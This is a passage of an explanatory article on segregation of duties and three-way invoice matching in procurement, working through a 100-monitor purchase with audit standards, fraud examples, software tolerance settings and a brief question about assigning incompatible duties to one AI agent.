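# Segregation of duties and three-way matching in corporate procurement

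## How a company buys goods, and who does what

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction among people so that no one person can both commit a wrong and hide it. Companies use it wherever money or goods change hands, and procurement, the buying of goods and services from outside suppliers, is a standard case. In procurement, companies combine it with the three-way match, in which the company compares its purchase order, its record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice before paying. Segregation of duties applies to the match too, because different people write the three records.

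Companies rarely publish their purchasing manuals, but state agencies and public universities do, and they buy office equipment in much the same way as private firms. UC Davis departments together spend about $550 million a year. *Internal Control Practices*, the university's page for those departments, recommends that different people approve purchases, receive the goods, reconcile the financial records and count the inventory.

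Suppose a company orders 100 monitors at $200 each. The supplier delivers 90 but bills for 100 at $204 each. About half a dozen people handle this purchase from the first request to the payment, and nearly all of them work from a record that somebody else wrote.

### From the need to the order

An office manager wants the monitors, so she fills in a purchase requisition, which is an internal request to buy something, made before the company has committed to any supplier. She describes the monitors, states how many she wants and usually names the budget that will pay for them. The requisition is written for the person who must approve it and has no force outside the company.

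That person is normally a manager with authority over the budget. IBM's *Procure to Pay (P2P) automation*, a software vendor's overview of the cycle, describes a system that routes each requisition to a manager according to the department, the budget or the type of item. ("Procure to pay" is the trade's name for the whole sequence.) The manager decides whether the office needs 100 monitors and whether the company can afford them. The record of this decision is often just a name and a date against the requisition, but without it the buyer in the purchasing department has no authority to spend the money.

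The buyer, an employee in purchasing, now chooses a supplier. Most companies restrict the choice to approved suppliers, who are listed with their bank details in a supplier master file. If the monitor supplier is new, someone has to check it and add it to the file. In the arrangement IBM describes, suppliers can also enter and update their own details through an online portal. When the company later pays a supplier, it sends the money to whatever account is listed in the file.

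Then the buyer issues the purchase order, which commits the company to the purchase and states the items, quantities and prices, here 100 monitors at $200 each. Until then, the company could drop the idea at no cost. OASIS's *Universal Business Language Version 2.4*, a standard for the electronic documents that trading companies exchange, describes ordering as the step that creates a contractual obligation between buyer and seller. Under the standard, the supplier can accept the order, reject it or propose changes, such as another delivery date, a substitute product or a different price. A supplier that cannot hold the price can therefore say so before shipping anything.

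Three parties rely on the purchase order. The supplier ships what it lists. The staff who receive the goods use it to check that the right model has arrived. Accounts payable, the department or system that checks invoices and prepares payments, later compares the supplier's invoice with it.

When setting up the order, the buyer also decides how the company will measure what it receives. The New York State Comptroller's *Section Overview and Policies*, a chapter on receiving in the state's financial guide for its agencies, distinguishes orders by quantity from orders by amount. An order by quantity fixes a number of units and a unit price, which suits goods that can be counted, such as monitors. An order by amount fixes only a total sum, which suits work such as copier repair, where nobody knows in advance how much the job will take.

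### From the loading dock to the bank

The supplier packs the monitors and hands them to a carrier. This step produces several records, all created outside the buyer's company. The OASIS standard includes a dispatch notice, which the shipping party sends to the receiving party to confirm the shipment. The supplier can use it to state whether the order is coming complete or only in part. The sender normally also issues a packing list showing what is in each package, and the carrier may issue a waybill. The receiving staff can use these documents to know what to expect and when. Their value as evidence is limited, because a dispatch notice or packing list is the supplier's account of what it sent, which may differ from what arrived.

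The company needs its own record of what arrived, in what quantity and when. A receiving clerk writes this receipt record. In the monitor purchase, the clerk records that 90 monitors arrived.

New York's guide requires agencies to record what they received, the quantity, the date and who took it in. The clerk should make the entry when the goods arrive, and no later than the next business day. Each delivery gets its own receipt, so a later shipment of ten more monitors would need a separate entry. Staff can attach supporting information such as packing slips, courier numbers and serial numbers. The guide treats receiving as an independent point of control and tells agencies to do and record it outside the payment process.

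An archived US Geological Survey manual chapter, *Receipt for Goods and Services*, describes a paper system in which one copy of the order form served as the receiving report. Staff used it to record that goods had arrived and whether they were accepted or rejected. In current systems, the clerk more often fills in a screen linked to the order number. In both cases, accounts payable is the main reader. The supplier may also be told the result, since the OASIS standard includes a message from the receiving party to the shipping party that can report shortages and damaged items.

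The supplier then sends an invoice, which the USGS defines as the original of the contractor's bill or written request for payment. Under that definition, a proper invoice must include the order number, a description, the quantity, the unit price and the extended price (the unit price multiplied by the quantity). The order number lets accounts payable find the order being billed. The invoice is the only one of the three matched records that the supplier writes. For the monitors, it lists 100 units at $204 each.

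Accounts payable now gathers the records. At the public colleges that follow the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, this department receives, or can open electronically, the purchase requisitions, purchase orders, receiving records and supplier invoices. It assembles the related ones before preparing a payment. The manual allows paper or electronic matching, as long as an auditor can trace the paper trail afterwards. For the monitor purchase, the clerk or the system has an order for 100 at $200, a receipt record for 90 and an invoice for 100 at $204.

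If the records agree, or differ by less than a tolerance (a difference the company accepts without review), the invoice goes forward for payment. Otherwise, it becomes an exception, and the company holds it until someone resolves it. The Research Foundation of SUNY, which administers research funds for New York's state university, describes two ways to move a held invoice forward in its procedure *Two, Three, and Four Way Matching* (2011). Someone can resolve the reason for the hold, or someone with the authority can release the hold manually. In both cases, the approval check then runs again.

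The last step is payment. An employee with authority over the company's money authorizes it, and the bank sends the funds to the account in the supplier master file. That employee has probably never seen the monitors, so the decision relies on the match, which in turn relies on the clerk's count. In New York, an agency has to certify to the Comptroller that a claim is "just, true and correct", and the guide presents receiving as the agency's reasonable assurance for doing so. Georgia's manual forbids giving any one employee the authority to issue the order, match the receiving evidence and the invoice, and authorize the payment.

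The payment creates an entry in the accounts. The department whose budget covered the cost uses that entry to reconcile its ledger, which UC Davis asks its departments to do every month. An auditor may also examine the entry years later.

### The losses at stake

Without these divisions, the simplest way to steal from the company is to invent a supplier. An employee sets up a shell company, gets it into the supplier master file and sends in bills for goods that never existed. If the same employee can also confirm that the goods arrived, nobody else has a reason to question the bills.

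A real supplier can also bill for goods it hasn't delivered. A company that pays on the invoice alone will pay for monitors that haven't left the warehouse, whether the supplier meant to cheat or billed early and shipped late. Overbilling is a milder variant, in which the goods arrive but the invoice shows a higher price than agreed or a larger quantity than delivered.

Goods can also go missing inside the company. UC Davis lists purchases for personal use among the likely consequences when one person controls the buying, and theft among the consequences of leaving delivered goods unsecured. An employee might order a monitor the office never needed and take it home, or someone might steal a needed monitor after delivery. Either way, the company pays for equipment it does not have.

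Duplicate payment happens when a supplier sends the same bill twice, or when a paper copy and an electronic copy both reach accounts payable. UC Davis tells its staff to check for prior payment when they review an invoice. *Evidence of receipt of goods*, a rule on field audits in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires the agency to cancel or void a delivery receipt once it has supported one claim, so that nobody can use it to support another.

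Many wrong payments are honest mistakes. For example, a clerk miscounts a pallet, a buyer types the wrong price, or a supplier's billing system uses last month's price list. According to the New York guide, the purpose of separating purchasing, receiving and accounts payable is to reduce the risk of "error, waste, or wrongful acts". The facts of the monitor purchase don't show whether the supplier was careless or dishonest, and accounts payable doesn't need to know that to hold the invoice.

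The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has figures for part of this list. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, all investigated by its certified members. Billing schemes, ACFE's term for getting an employer to pay invoices that are fictitious, inflated or for personal purchases, appeared in 21% of the cases. The median loss was $90,000, and the median scheme ran for 14 months before detection. Theft or misuse of assets other than cash appeared in 23%, with a median loss of $75,000.

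Those percentages describe only the cases that examiners submitted, so they do not measure how often companies suffer such frauds. The categories also fit the purchase cycle loosely. Noncash theft, for instance, includes stolen customer data, which is unrelated to receiving goods. Because ACFE studies only fraud by people against their own employers, the count excludes honest mistakes and overbilling by suppliers without inside help. The survey is good evidence that false invoices are a common and expensive form of employee fraud, but it does not measure companies' total losses from bad invoices.

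### Software that takes several steps

Software has long done some of this work, routing requisitions and comparing records by fixed rules. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and other systems to carry out several steps toward a goal. If asked to equip an office, an agent might compare suppliers, fill in the purchase order and send it with little or no human help.

Some accounting and purchasing departments now use such agents. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO, the committee whose internal control framework many companies follow, describes agents that coordinate and perform multi-step tasks with minimal human input. Its example is an agent that pulls ledger data, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks and compiles the results for review. COSO separately lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders as a use of AI, and IBM sells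 prebuilt agents for procurement.

A company could go further and give one agent both the buyer's job and the receiving clerk's. The agent would order the 100 monitors and enter how many arrived, and accounts payable would compare the invoice with those two records, as before. Would that comparison still protect the company, and if not, what could restore the protection?

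## Which duties must be kept apart, and why

Two duties are incompatible, and must be kept apart, if a person who holds both could do something wrong and conceal it. Ordering goods and confirming their delivery are one such pair, and a purchase involves several others. The same person can do tasks that don't create this risk. For example, the office manager who requested the monitors can also set them up on the desks, and one clerk can match a hundred invoices in a row.

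### Four functions

Auditors commonly sort the duties in a transaction into four functions. Authorization is the decision to enter into the transaction. Custody is control of the asset, such as monitors in a stockroom or money in an account. Recording is entering the transaction in the company's books. Reconciliation is comparing records with one another or with the asset, and following up any difference.

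The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments, illustrates the four functions with a cash office. Robert takes customers' payments to the bank. Michael checks that each day's deposit arrived in full and on time, Angela adjusts the accounting records, and Beth signs checks and moves money between accounts. Robert could steal some of the cash, but he couldn't alter the records to hide the theft, and Michael would find the deposit short.

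Standards differ slightly on which duties to separate. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also writes their internal control standards, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), commonly called the Green Book. The Green Book calls for separating the duties of authorizing transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets. A later passage shortens the list to authority, custody and accounting. COSO's 2013 framework, the model for much of the Green Book, lists recording, authorizing, approving and handling the asset, and elsewhere describes reconciliation as a control of its own.

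The everyday steps of requesting, approving, receiving and paying do not match these functions one to one. A request commits no money, so it involves none of the four. Approval is authorization, and the buyer also exercises authority when she picks the supplier and issues the order. Receiving combines custody and recording, because the clerk holds the monitors and writes the receipt record. Payment involves all four: accounts payable records the debt and reconciles the three documents, a senior employee authorizes the payment, and whoever can release money from the bank has custody of the cash.

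On a strict reading of the list, the receiving clerk already combines two duties that should be kept apart, because she both handles the goods and records their receipt. Suppose 100 monitors arrive and she takes ten home but records 100. The order, the receipt record and the invoice all agree, so the company pays in full. The theft comes to light only if somebody else counts the monitors. The Washington handbook strongly advises against letting the person in charge of stock also count it.

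### Can one person commit the wrong and hide it?

The four functions are a shortcut for a more basic test. *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties* (Kobelsky, 2014) describes duties as adequately segregated when no individual can "both perpetrate and conceal errors or fraud" in the normal course of their work. To test two tasks, a company works out what error or fraud a person could commit through one of them and which colleague would normally notice. If the other task would let the person hide it from that colleague, the two tasks are incompatible.

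If a buyer also receives deliveries, she can order an extra monitor for herself, record it as delivered, and carry it to her car. Nothing in the paperwork would be false, because the company did order the monitor, the supplier did deliver it, and the invoice is correct. If a clerk at the loading dock records deliveries instead, the monitor normally ends up in a stockroom or with an office that didn't request it, and somebody is likely to ask questions.

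Even when duties pass the test, a clerk with access to the stockroom can steal something once, but she has to expect that a colleague's records will show the gap. The test also covers only what people can do in the "normal course" of their duties, which excludes borrowing a colleague's password or agreeing with a colleague to steal together.

Some combinations of duties pass the test even though they are on the list. *Implementing Segregation of Duties* (Ferroni, 2016), an article for the information-systems auditors' association ISACA, argues that one person may hold an asset and record it if someone else independently authorizes or verifies the work. The article also applies the rule to each asset rather than each job title, so two employees may take turns recording and authorizing as long as neither does both for the same item. By that logic, two buyers could receive each other's orders.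 A company that wants more distance can separate duties between departments, or even legal entities, instead of between individuals.

Kobelsky goes further and questions the usual list itself. The theoretical literature, the auditing standards and textbooks, and the practices of real organizations differ significantly from one another, he finds, and there has been little research on how companies should decide which duties to separate. His alternative has three sets of tasks:

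- holding an asset, valuing it, making decisions about it and recording it
- authorizing those actions, reconciling the results, and recording both
- a further level of authorization and reconciliation, which covers the people who did the authorizing and reconciling

Kobelsky distinguishes primary separations, which let a company detect errors, from secondary ones, which help it keep its controls consistent over time. Under his model, the clerk who receives the monitors could also hold and record them, provided that other people approved the purchase and reconciled the count. Companies already do something close to this. Kobelsky built the model by combining earlier literature, so it is based on arguments about logic and cost, not evidence of which arrangement loses less money. Both his model and the standards separate authorization from custody. They differ mostly on whether the person who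 holds an asset may also record it.

### Five conflicting pairs

Five pairs of duties cause most of the problems in purchasing when the same person holds both. That person can commit a fraud and hide it, and the company loses a chance to catch an honest mistake.

| Duties held by one person | Fraud this permits | How the person hides it | Honest mistake that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and approve | Buying goods for personal use | No manager asks whether the office needs them | Requesting 100 monitors for an office of ten |
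| Order and receive | Ordering goods and keeping them, or paying for goods that never came | She enters them as delivered | Ordering the wrong model and accepting it |
| Receive and pay | Paying a cooperating supplier for a short delivery | She writes a receipt record that fits the invoice | Miscounting, then paying on the miscount |
| Edit the supplier master file and pay | Paying an invented supplier, or diverting a real supplier's money | The payment goes to a supplier on the approved list | Mistyping an account number and paying into it |
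| Match invoices and release exceptions | Paying an inflated invoice | She releases the hold herself | Dismissing a real discrepancy as a clerical slip |

Different people must request and approve a purchase because the approving manager is the only person whose job is to ask whether the company should buy the goods at all. Everyone after her checks only that the company got what it ordered and paid the agreed price, so those checks don't catch an unnecessary purchase.

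Kickbacks exploit a similar gap. The Office of the Washington State Auditor describes a scheme in which a supplier bribes an employee to award it a contract, possibly at a bad price and without competing bids. The goods arrive as ordered and the invoice matches the order, so separating receiving from buying does not expose the bribe. The handbook recommends that a second person review the choice of supplier, the terms and the prices.

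Ordering and receiving must be kept apart because an employee who does both can order goods and take them, a fraud the Washington handbook calls "order and take". The employee may use the goods, sell them privately, or return them to the shop for credits or gift cards. Goods that are later returned do arrive first, so a colleague who checked on the day of delivery would have seen them.

An employee who both orders goods and records their receipt can make the company pay for goods that never arrive. She orders 100 monitors from a supplier that she owns or that is in on the scheme, and records 100 as received. The supplier then bills for 100. The purchase order, receipt and invoice match when accounts payable compares them, but she wrote the first two, and she or her accomplice wrote the third.

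An employee who both receives goods and pays for them can commit fraud even when the order is genuine. For example, if a supplier delivers 90 monitors against an order for 100 at $200 each, the employee can record 100, release the full payment and split the extra $2,000 with the supplier. Combining these duties is also risky with an honest employee, who may want to clear an overdue invoice and confirm the delivery without checking it. This is a practical reason for New York's rule that agencies receive goods separately from the payment process.

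**Editing the supplier master file and paying suppliers** must be kept apart because a clerk who does both can commit the shell-company fraud, or change a real supplier's bank account details and collect its money. In the second case, the order, delivery and invoice are all genuine, so three-way matching won't detect the fraud, although the unpaid supplier will eventually complain. The Washington handbook also warns against letting buyers add suppliers.

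**Matching invoices and releasing exceptions.** Holding an invoice is useful only if someone other than the person who wants it paid decides whether to release it. In the monitor purchase, the company owes $18,000 for 90 monitors at the agreed price, but the supplier has billed $20,400. A clerk who can both run the match and release the hold can pay the extra $2,400 without anyone else reviewing it.

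The Washington handbook treats some conflicts as more serious than others. It strongly advises local governments never to let the person who processes supplier payments also authorize them, print or handle checks, or serve as the officer who audits them. For a buyer who also receives goods, it suggests only spot checks, a review of purchasing activity and a policy for tracking "small and attractive" items, such as computers. The difference probably reflects the size of the possible loss. Someone who controls payments can reach the whole bank balance, whereas a buyer who receives goods can take only what they can carry off or resell. That limit is less reassuring for purchases that involve no physical delivery, such as services.

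### Theft and honest error

Segregation of duties has two purposes, and COSO states both. When a company divides key responsibilities between at least two employees, fraud requires collusion between people who were supposed to check each other. Having more than one person perform or review a transaction also makes it more likely that someone will find an error. The two purposes work in different ways, but dividing duties among people serves both, so companies seldom have to distinguish them.

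Deterring theft depends on the second person's interests. A dishonest buyer would have to recruit the receiving clerk, who might refuse, demand a share or report the buyer. The clerk is an obstacle to theft even if she often miscounts deliveries.

Catching an error depends on what the second person knows. A receiving clerk notices that the supplier sent the wrong model because she can compare what is in the box with the order. If she copies the quantity from the order without opening the box, she catches no errors, however honest she is.

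Separating duties is meant to deter theft and catch errors, but only the second purpose applies to an ordinary matching program, which has no motive to steal and can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal. A program that works from an outdated price list can repeat the same mistake on every order. A second copy that uses the same list would add another approval but no new information. A second program can catch the error only if it uses different data or works in a different way.

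A dishonest person can still steal by changing the software's rules or the data it reads. GAO therefore extends segregation of duties to the people who run the systems. For example, managers might divide the design, testing and introduction of new software among different people so that no one person controls every critical stage. An AI agent chooses some of its own steps, so a company can't assume that it will behave like a program with fixed rules.

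Current definitions are still written for human workers. GAO refers to dividing duties among "different people", and Nascimento (2026), in *Building Effective Internal Controls*, describes dividing responsibilities "among employees". Under the Green Book's note on AI, managers should design controls for risks in the data sources and later processing when their organization relies on AI to inform, influence or carry out decisions. This advice covers errors from bad data, but not whether a single AI system may hold two incompatible duties.

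### What the standards and laws require

GAO's Green Book is binding on federal executive branch agencies, and state and local governments and nonprofit organizations may adopt it too. The 2025 revision, which replaced the 2014 edition and took effect with fiscal year 2026, tells managers to consider segregating duties when they design controls, so that different people hold incompatible duties. Where that isn't practical, because of limited staff, for example, managers must find another way to reduce the risk. COSO's 2013 framework, written for organizations generally, has almost the same rule. Both leave managers to work out which duties conflict in their own processes.

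In US law, the duty to have a system of internal accounting controls comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which is better known for prohibiting bribery of foreign officials. The requirement covers every US-traded company, whatever its size, according to *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

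The act sets four objectives for that system, which closely resemble the four functions. Companies need reasonable assurance that employees carry out transactions as management has authorized. In the text published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, companies must also record transactions well enough to account for their assets, allow access to assets only with management's authorization, and compare recorded assets with existing ones at reasonable intervals. The provision does not require different people to do these things, so a company could in principle meet all four objectives some other way, although it would be hard to give reasonable assurance if one employee did everything. The act separately forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent the controls or falsify the books.

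The law firm Mayer Brown (2017) argues that the provision covers only accounting controls. Even this narrow reading includes purchasing, since each purchase brings in goods, sends out money and creates entries in the accounts.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*15 USC 7262*) added a duty to report. A company's annual report must state that management is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting and must assess how effective those controls were at the end of the year. The section does not mention segregation of duties either. Its effect is indirect, because managers who sign such an assessment have a reason to find out who can both create a supplier and pay it.

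*SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd* (1983), an early case under the 1977 act, shows what happens when a company combines nearly all of these duties. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia described a rare-coin dealer in Atlanta where one salesperson could appraise a coin, buy it with a check he alone had drawn, count it into inventory, value it there and sell it. Nobody supervised or reviewed this work. In the accounts office, a single employee kept the ledgers, made the bank deposits, issued checks and reconciled the bank statements. An outside accountant could not establish whether particular items had sold at a profit, or had sold at all. Checks totaling about $1.7 million had been made out to the company's president, his affiliates or cash with no supporting documents.

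The president, Joseph Hale, had also sold the company a collection of commemorative medallions, which he valued at $225,000, in exchange for shares. A former employee who received inventory testified that he told her not to write a purchase order, contrary to normal policy. He then had her initial lists that he had prepared, including the values, as though she had inspected the medallions. The records therefore indicated that a second person had checked the delivery, although all the information came from the seller. The company's auditors later cut the value of the bronze medallions from $195,000 to $60,000.

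The court ruled for the SEC on every count. The complaint also covered misleading statements to shareholders and missing filings, so the judgment doesn't show that a lack of segregation of duties alone would break the law. However, the court said the SEC's case was mainly about the breakdown of internal controls and accounting.

### When there are too few people

World-Wide Coin had more than 40 employees before Hale took over in 1979 and three when the SEC sued in 1981. With only three people to do half a dozen jobs, a company has to combine some of them. The Washington handbook addresses this problem for local governments with fewer than 20 or even fewer than ten employees.

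A company that cannot separate duties can add a check called a compensating control. In an example from COSO, a salesperson can change the price list, so someone unconnected with sales periodically reviews the changes and the reasons for them. For purchasing, the Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests that managers approve each new supplier, compare suppliers' addresses and phone numbers with those of employees, and check that delivered goods are on the premises. It also recommends getting bank statements directly from the bank.

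A small government can also hire an accountant for periodic reviews, ask an elected official to do them, trade oversight with a neighboring town, or have the county process its payments. Compulsory vacations help too, provided that a colleague does the absent person's work instead of leaving it to pile up, because a fraud that needs daily attention is hard to keep going while the person committing it is away.

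An owner with one office employee might therefore make the payments herself and let the employee order and receive goods. This protects the bank account better than the opposite arrangement, but it lacks the independent check on deliveries that a separate receiving clerk provides.

Duties are kept apart partly because separation can catch a problem before payment. A receiving clerk who finds ten monitors missing can stop the payment, while a monthly reviewer may not find the shortage until the money has gone. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones, which find problems afterwards, and notes that the value of detection depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. Reviews also tend to cover only a sample, and they depend on a reviewer who understands the risks. Even a simple rule, such as requiring two signatures on every check, can fail. The Washington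 handbook warns that some banks do not monitor for the second signature.

Reviewers also need the time and power to act. World-Wide Coin's bookkeeper had a nominal supervisor who worked full-time for another company and was rarely available. Two successive auditing firms warned the company about its lack of segregation of duties, but management changed little or nothing.

When one employee both orders and receives goods, the hardest thing to replace is a separate source of information about what was received. Suppose the employee orders 100 monitors, takes ten home and records 100 as received. The order, receipt record and invoice will all agree, so the owner cannot discover the theft by reviewing them and has to count the monitors. Counting works for monitors, which stay on the desks, but it is much harder to check printer paper that the office has already used or a copier repair that nobody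 else watched.

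## How the purchase order, receipt and invoice are matched

Companies match an invoice one order line at a time. An order line is a single item on the purchase order with its own quantity and price, so an order for monitors and cables has two lines. For each line on the invoice, the accounts payable clerk or the software goes through the same steps:

1. Find the order line that the supplier is billing for, normally by the order number. If there isn't one, the invoice becomes an exception.
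2. Add the quantity on this invoice to whatever the supplier has already billed for that line.
3. Compare the total with the quantity ordered and the quantity received.
4. Compare the unit price on the invoice with the unit price on the order.
5. Allow for the tolerance on each comparison.
6. Release the invoice for payment if every comparison passes, and hold it if any of them fails.

Steps 2 to 5 come down to three inequalities, which use these symbols:

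| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the monitors |
|---|---|---|
| O | Quantity ordered | 100 |
| R | Total quantity recorded as received so far | 90 |
| B | Quantity billed on earlier invoices | 0 |
| q | Quantity on this invoice | 100 |
| P | Unit price on the order | $200 |
| p | Unit price on this invoice | $204 |
| s | Quantity tolerance | 0% |
| t | Price tolerance | 3% |

- Order test: B + q ≤ O × (1 + s)
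- Receipt test: B + q ≤ R × (1 + s)
- Price test: p ≤ P × (1 + t)

Software makers describe the same tests in their manuals. Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching*, a page from an older release of its accounting software, requires that the quantity billed not exceed the quantity ordered or received and that the invoice price not exceed the order price, within the company's tolerances. SAP, another large software maker, compares the quantity on the new invoice with the quantity delivered minus the quantity already invoiced. This is equivalent to the receipt test, but it subtracts earlier invoices from the delivery instead of adding them to the new invoice.

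The monitor invoice passes the order test because it bills for 100 monitors and the company ordered 100. It also passes the price test because the billed price of $204 is below $206, the most that a 3% tolerance on the $200 order price allows. It fails the receipt test because the company received only 90 monitors. The company therefore holds the whole $20,400 payment, even though it owes the supplier $18,000 for the 90 monitors it received.

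Of the $2,400 difference, $2,040 is for the ten missing monitors at the invoiced price, and $360 is the extra $4 on each of the other 90. If accounts payable asks for a corrected invoice and the supplier bills for 90 monitors at $204, the total falls to $18,360 and the invoice passes all three tests. The company then pays $360 more than it agreed to, and nobody reviews the overcharge. A supplier that knew the tolerance could have charged $206 per monitor and collected $540 more than agreed.

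All three tests detect only overcharging. According to Oracle's *Using Approval*, the program places a matching hold only when the invoice exceeds the purchasing record by more than the tolerance. Similarly, in SAP an invoice price below the lower limit produces a warning, but only one above the upper limit blocks payment. This makes sense for a control against overpayment, but it means that an unusually low price, which might indicate that the supplier has sent a cheaper model, doesn't stop the invoice.

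One failed line can also delay payment for the others, since SAP blocks the entire invoice even if only one item has a discrepancy. If the supplier had billed for $1,000 of cables on the same invoice, and all of them had arrived, it would still not be paid for them until someone resolved the problem with the monitors. The supplier would have a good reason to correct its bill, but it would also be calling the clerk to ask for money that the company does owe.

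### Two, three or four records

A two-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order but not with the receipt. It would have let the original monitor invoice through, and the company would have paid $20,400 for 90 monitors.

A four-way match adds a record of acceptance. *Vendor Payment Processes and Updates* (Fugate, 2018), a presentation for the US Defense Logistics Agency, defines acceptance as acknowledging that goods or services meet the contract's requirements for quality and quantity. If an inspector rejects five of the 90 monitors for cracked screens, the quantity received is 90 but the quantity accepted is 85. The four-way match then holds any bill for more than 85.

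| Match | Records compared with the invoice | Original invoice, 100 at $204 | Corrected invoice, 90 at $204 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Purchase order | Passes; company pays $20,400 | Passes; company pays $18,360 |
| Three-way | Purchase order and receipt record | Held | Passes; company pays $18,360 |
| Four-way | Purchase order, receipt record and acceptance record | Held | Held, because the inspector accepted only 85 |

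Acceptance does not replace the receipt record. Fugate notes that acceptance may take place before delivery, depending on the contract. An inspector could approve 100 monitors at the supplier's warehouse, and ten could still go missing in transit.

Stricter matching takes longer because somebody has to count and inspect the goods and enter the results, so many companies use it selectively. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* uses the example of an invented company, Fabrikam. Its Malaysian division uses two-way matching by default but applies three-way matching to computers from one supplier, because some suppliers there have had delivery problems. When ordering, a purchasing clerk also switches the order line for wireless mice to three-way matching and leaves the line for USB drives on two-way.

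All the goods arrive, but a worker in the receiving department is interrupted and doesn't enter the receipt. When the invoice comes in, the computers, billed at $5,000, fail the match because there is no receipt to compare them with. The mice fail for the same reason and also on price, because the supplier charged $41 each instead of $40, an increase of 2.5% against a tolerance of 2%. The match has therefore stopped $5,082 of goods that did arrive. The 200 USB drives, billed at $2,010, pass without a receipt and would have passed even if they had never arrived.

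Whoever chooses the type of match has some power over what gets paid. According to *Resolving Match Exceptions in Oracle Fusion*, an article from the Oracle users' group OATUG, buyers can decide on each purchase order whether a line needs a three-way match, whatever the default settings are. The supplier can't change this choice. But a dishonest buyer could order from an accomplice and set the line to two-way matching, which skips the receipt check, so the buyer wouldn't need a false receipt. In Microsoft's example, the bookkeeper may override the policy for a particular order only to make it stricter, which avoids this problem.

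For services ordered by amount, Oracle's *Invoice Tolerances* describes comparing the amount billed with the amount ordered or received. In Workday's purchasing software, customers record services as amounts for completed milestones, and they can exclude service lines from matching. Excluding them saves some paperwork, but the company then pays for services such as copier repair without a receipt record.

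### Partial deliveries and the clearing account

Suppliers often ship an order in several parts. The match handles this without a separate rule because it adds up earlier bills. If the monitor supplier bills correctly for the first 90 and later sends the other 10 with a second invoice, B is 90, q is 10 and R has risen to 100. The total billed equals the total received, so the second invoice passes.

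An invoice sent before all the goods arrive can also pass later without anyone overriding the hold. If the company keeps the original invoice for 100 monitors on hold and ten more monitors arrive the next week, the clerk's new entry raises R to 100, and the invoice passes the next time the software runs the match. The company then pays $20,400 for an order that should have cost $20,000, because the price is still within tolerance.

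After the first delivery, the company has 90 monitors and owes money for them, but has no invoice to enter in its accounts. Many systems record the debt in a clearing account, a temporary account for goods received but not yet billed. SAP's *Postings at Goods Receipt and Invoice Receipt* describes a system that multiplies the quantity received by the order price, adds that value ($18,000 for the monitors) to the stock account and puts the offsetting entry in the clearing account. Posting the invoice to the supplier's account cancels the entry in the clearing account.

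If the corrected invoice comes to $18,360, the company still has to account for the extra $360. SAP's *Entering Invoices with Variances* explains that a price variance goes either to the stock account or to a separate account for price differences, depending on how the company values the item. A manager could later notice from the price difference account that one supplier regularly charges 2% too much, even though none of its invoices failed the match. If the $360 goes to the stock account instead, it only raises the recorded value of the monitors slightly.

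The clearing account also shows when quantities don't agree. SAP's software lets staff post an invoice in the accounts while blocking its payment. If they post the original bill for 100 monitors, the $2,040 for the ten undelivered ones stays in the clearing account. SAP treats such a balance as a sign that more goods are due or, if the company has received more than the supplier has billed, that another invoice is due. When neither is coming, someone has to clear the balance, for example by canceling the invoice or returning the extra goods.

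Old balances in the clearing account can reveal mistakes that the match misses. Suppose the clerk records 100 monitors as received instead of 90, and the supplier correctly bills for 90 at $200 each. The invoice passes because 90 is less than 100, but $2,000 remains in the account for ten monitors that were recorded but never billed. If the supplier also bills for 100, the balance returns to zero and the account does not reveal the false receipt.

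### Tolerances and default settings

Companies set tolerances because small differences are common and checking them takes time. A supplier may round a unit price, or the exchange rate may move between the order and the invoice. If a clerk spends half an hour on a $3 difference, the check costs more than it saves.

Whether an invoice passes depends on the form of the tolerance as well as its size. Oracle lets companies define a quantity tolerance as a percentage or as a number of units. If the tolerance is 10% of the quantity received, a supplier that delivered 90 monitors could bill for up to 99, so the original invoice for 100 would fail. With a tolerance of ten units, it would pass, and the company would pay for all ten missing monitors. Neither form takes price into account, so a ten-unit tolerance could allow a much larger overpayment on servers than on staples.

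SAP instead measures a quantity variance by its value, multiplying the excess quantity by the order price. Ten missing monitors at $200 each make a variance of $2,000, while ten missing pens at 50 cents each make one of $5. With a $50 limit, the company can ignore the missing pens and still hold an invoice that includes a single missing monitor. This fits the purpose of the control better than counting units, although a supplier could still overbill slightly on many cheap items.

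An administrator who leaves a tolerance field blank, assuming that this allows no difference, can instead remove the limit altogether. In Oracle's software, a tolerance of zero percent allows no variance, but an active tolerance with no value allows unlimited variance. Oracle's *Setting Tolerance and Difference Limits* describes a similar problem in NetSuite, a separate accounting system that the company sells. If the limits are blank on the supplier's and subsidiary's records, the approval process skips the checks that use them.

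A correctly set tolerance has no effect unless the software applies it and the company acts on the result. An SAP support note describes a background program that posted invoices without checking the price or quantity tolerances the company had defined. According to a Microsoft guide, a company using Microsoft's finance software has to turn on invoice matching, choose the three-way policy and require approval for discrepancies. If it doesn't require approval, staff may see a warning icon next to a failed line and process the invoice anyway.

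Suppliers can learn how far they can raise prices without triggering a review. Government Executive's *Pentagon computer system leads to cost overruns* (2001) reported on an audit of an automated system that placed small orders for the US military. The auditors examined about a fifth of the orders one division processed in a year. They concluded that probably every supplier knew it could charge 25% more than the highest previous price before a manual review was supposed to happen.

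That system checked prices at purchase, but invoice matching can have the same weakness. Because the limit depended on the highest price already paid, each increase raised the limit for the next purchase. A $200 part could rise to $250, then $312.50, and reach about $610 by the fifth increase. A tolerance based on the agreed order price prevents this compounding, unless the buyer copies the price from the last invoice into the next order.

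Small tolerances add up across many purchases. A company that buys $5 million of goods a year with a 3% price tolerance could overpay by up to $150,000 without any invoice being flagged. Matching can't show this pattern because it checks one line at a time, but a report of each supplier's total price differences over the year would.

### Charges that nobody compares

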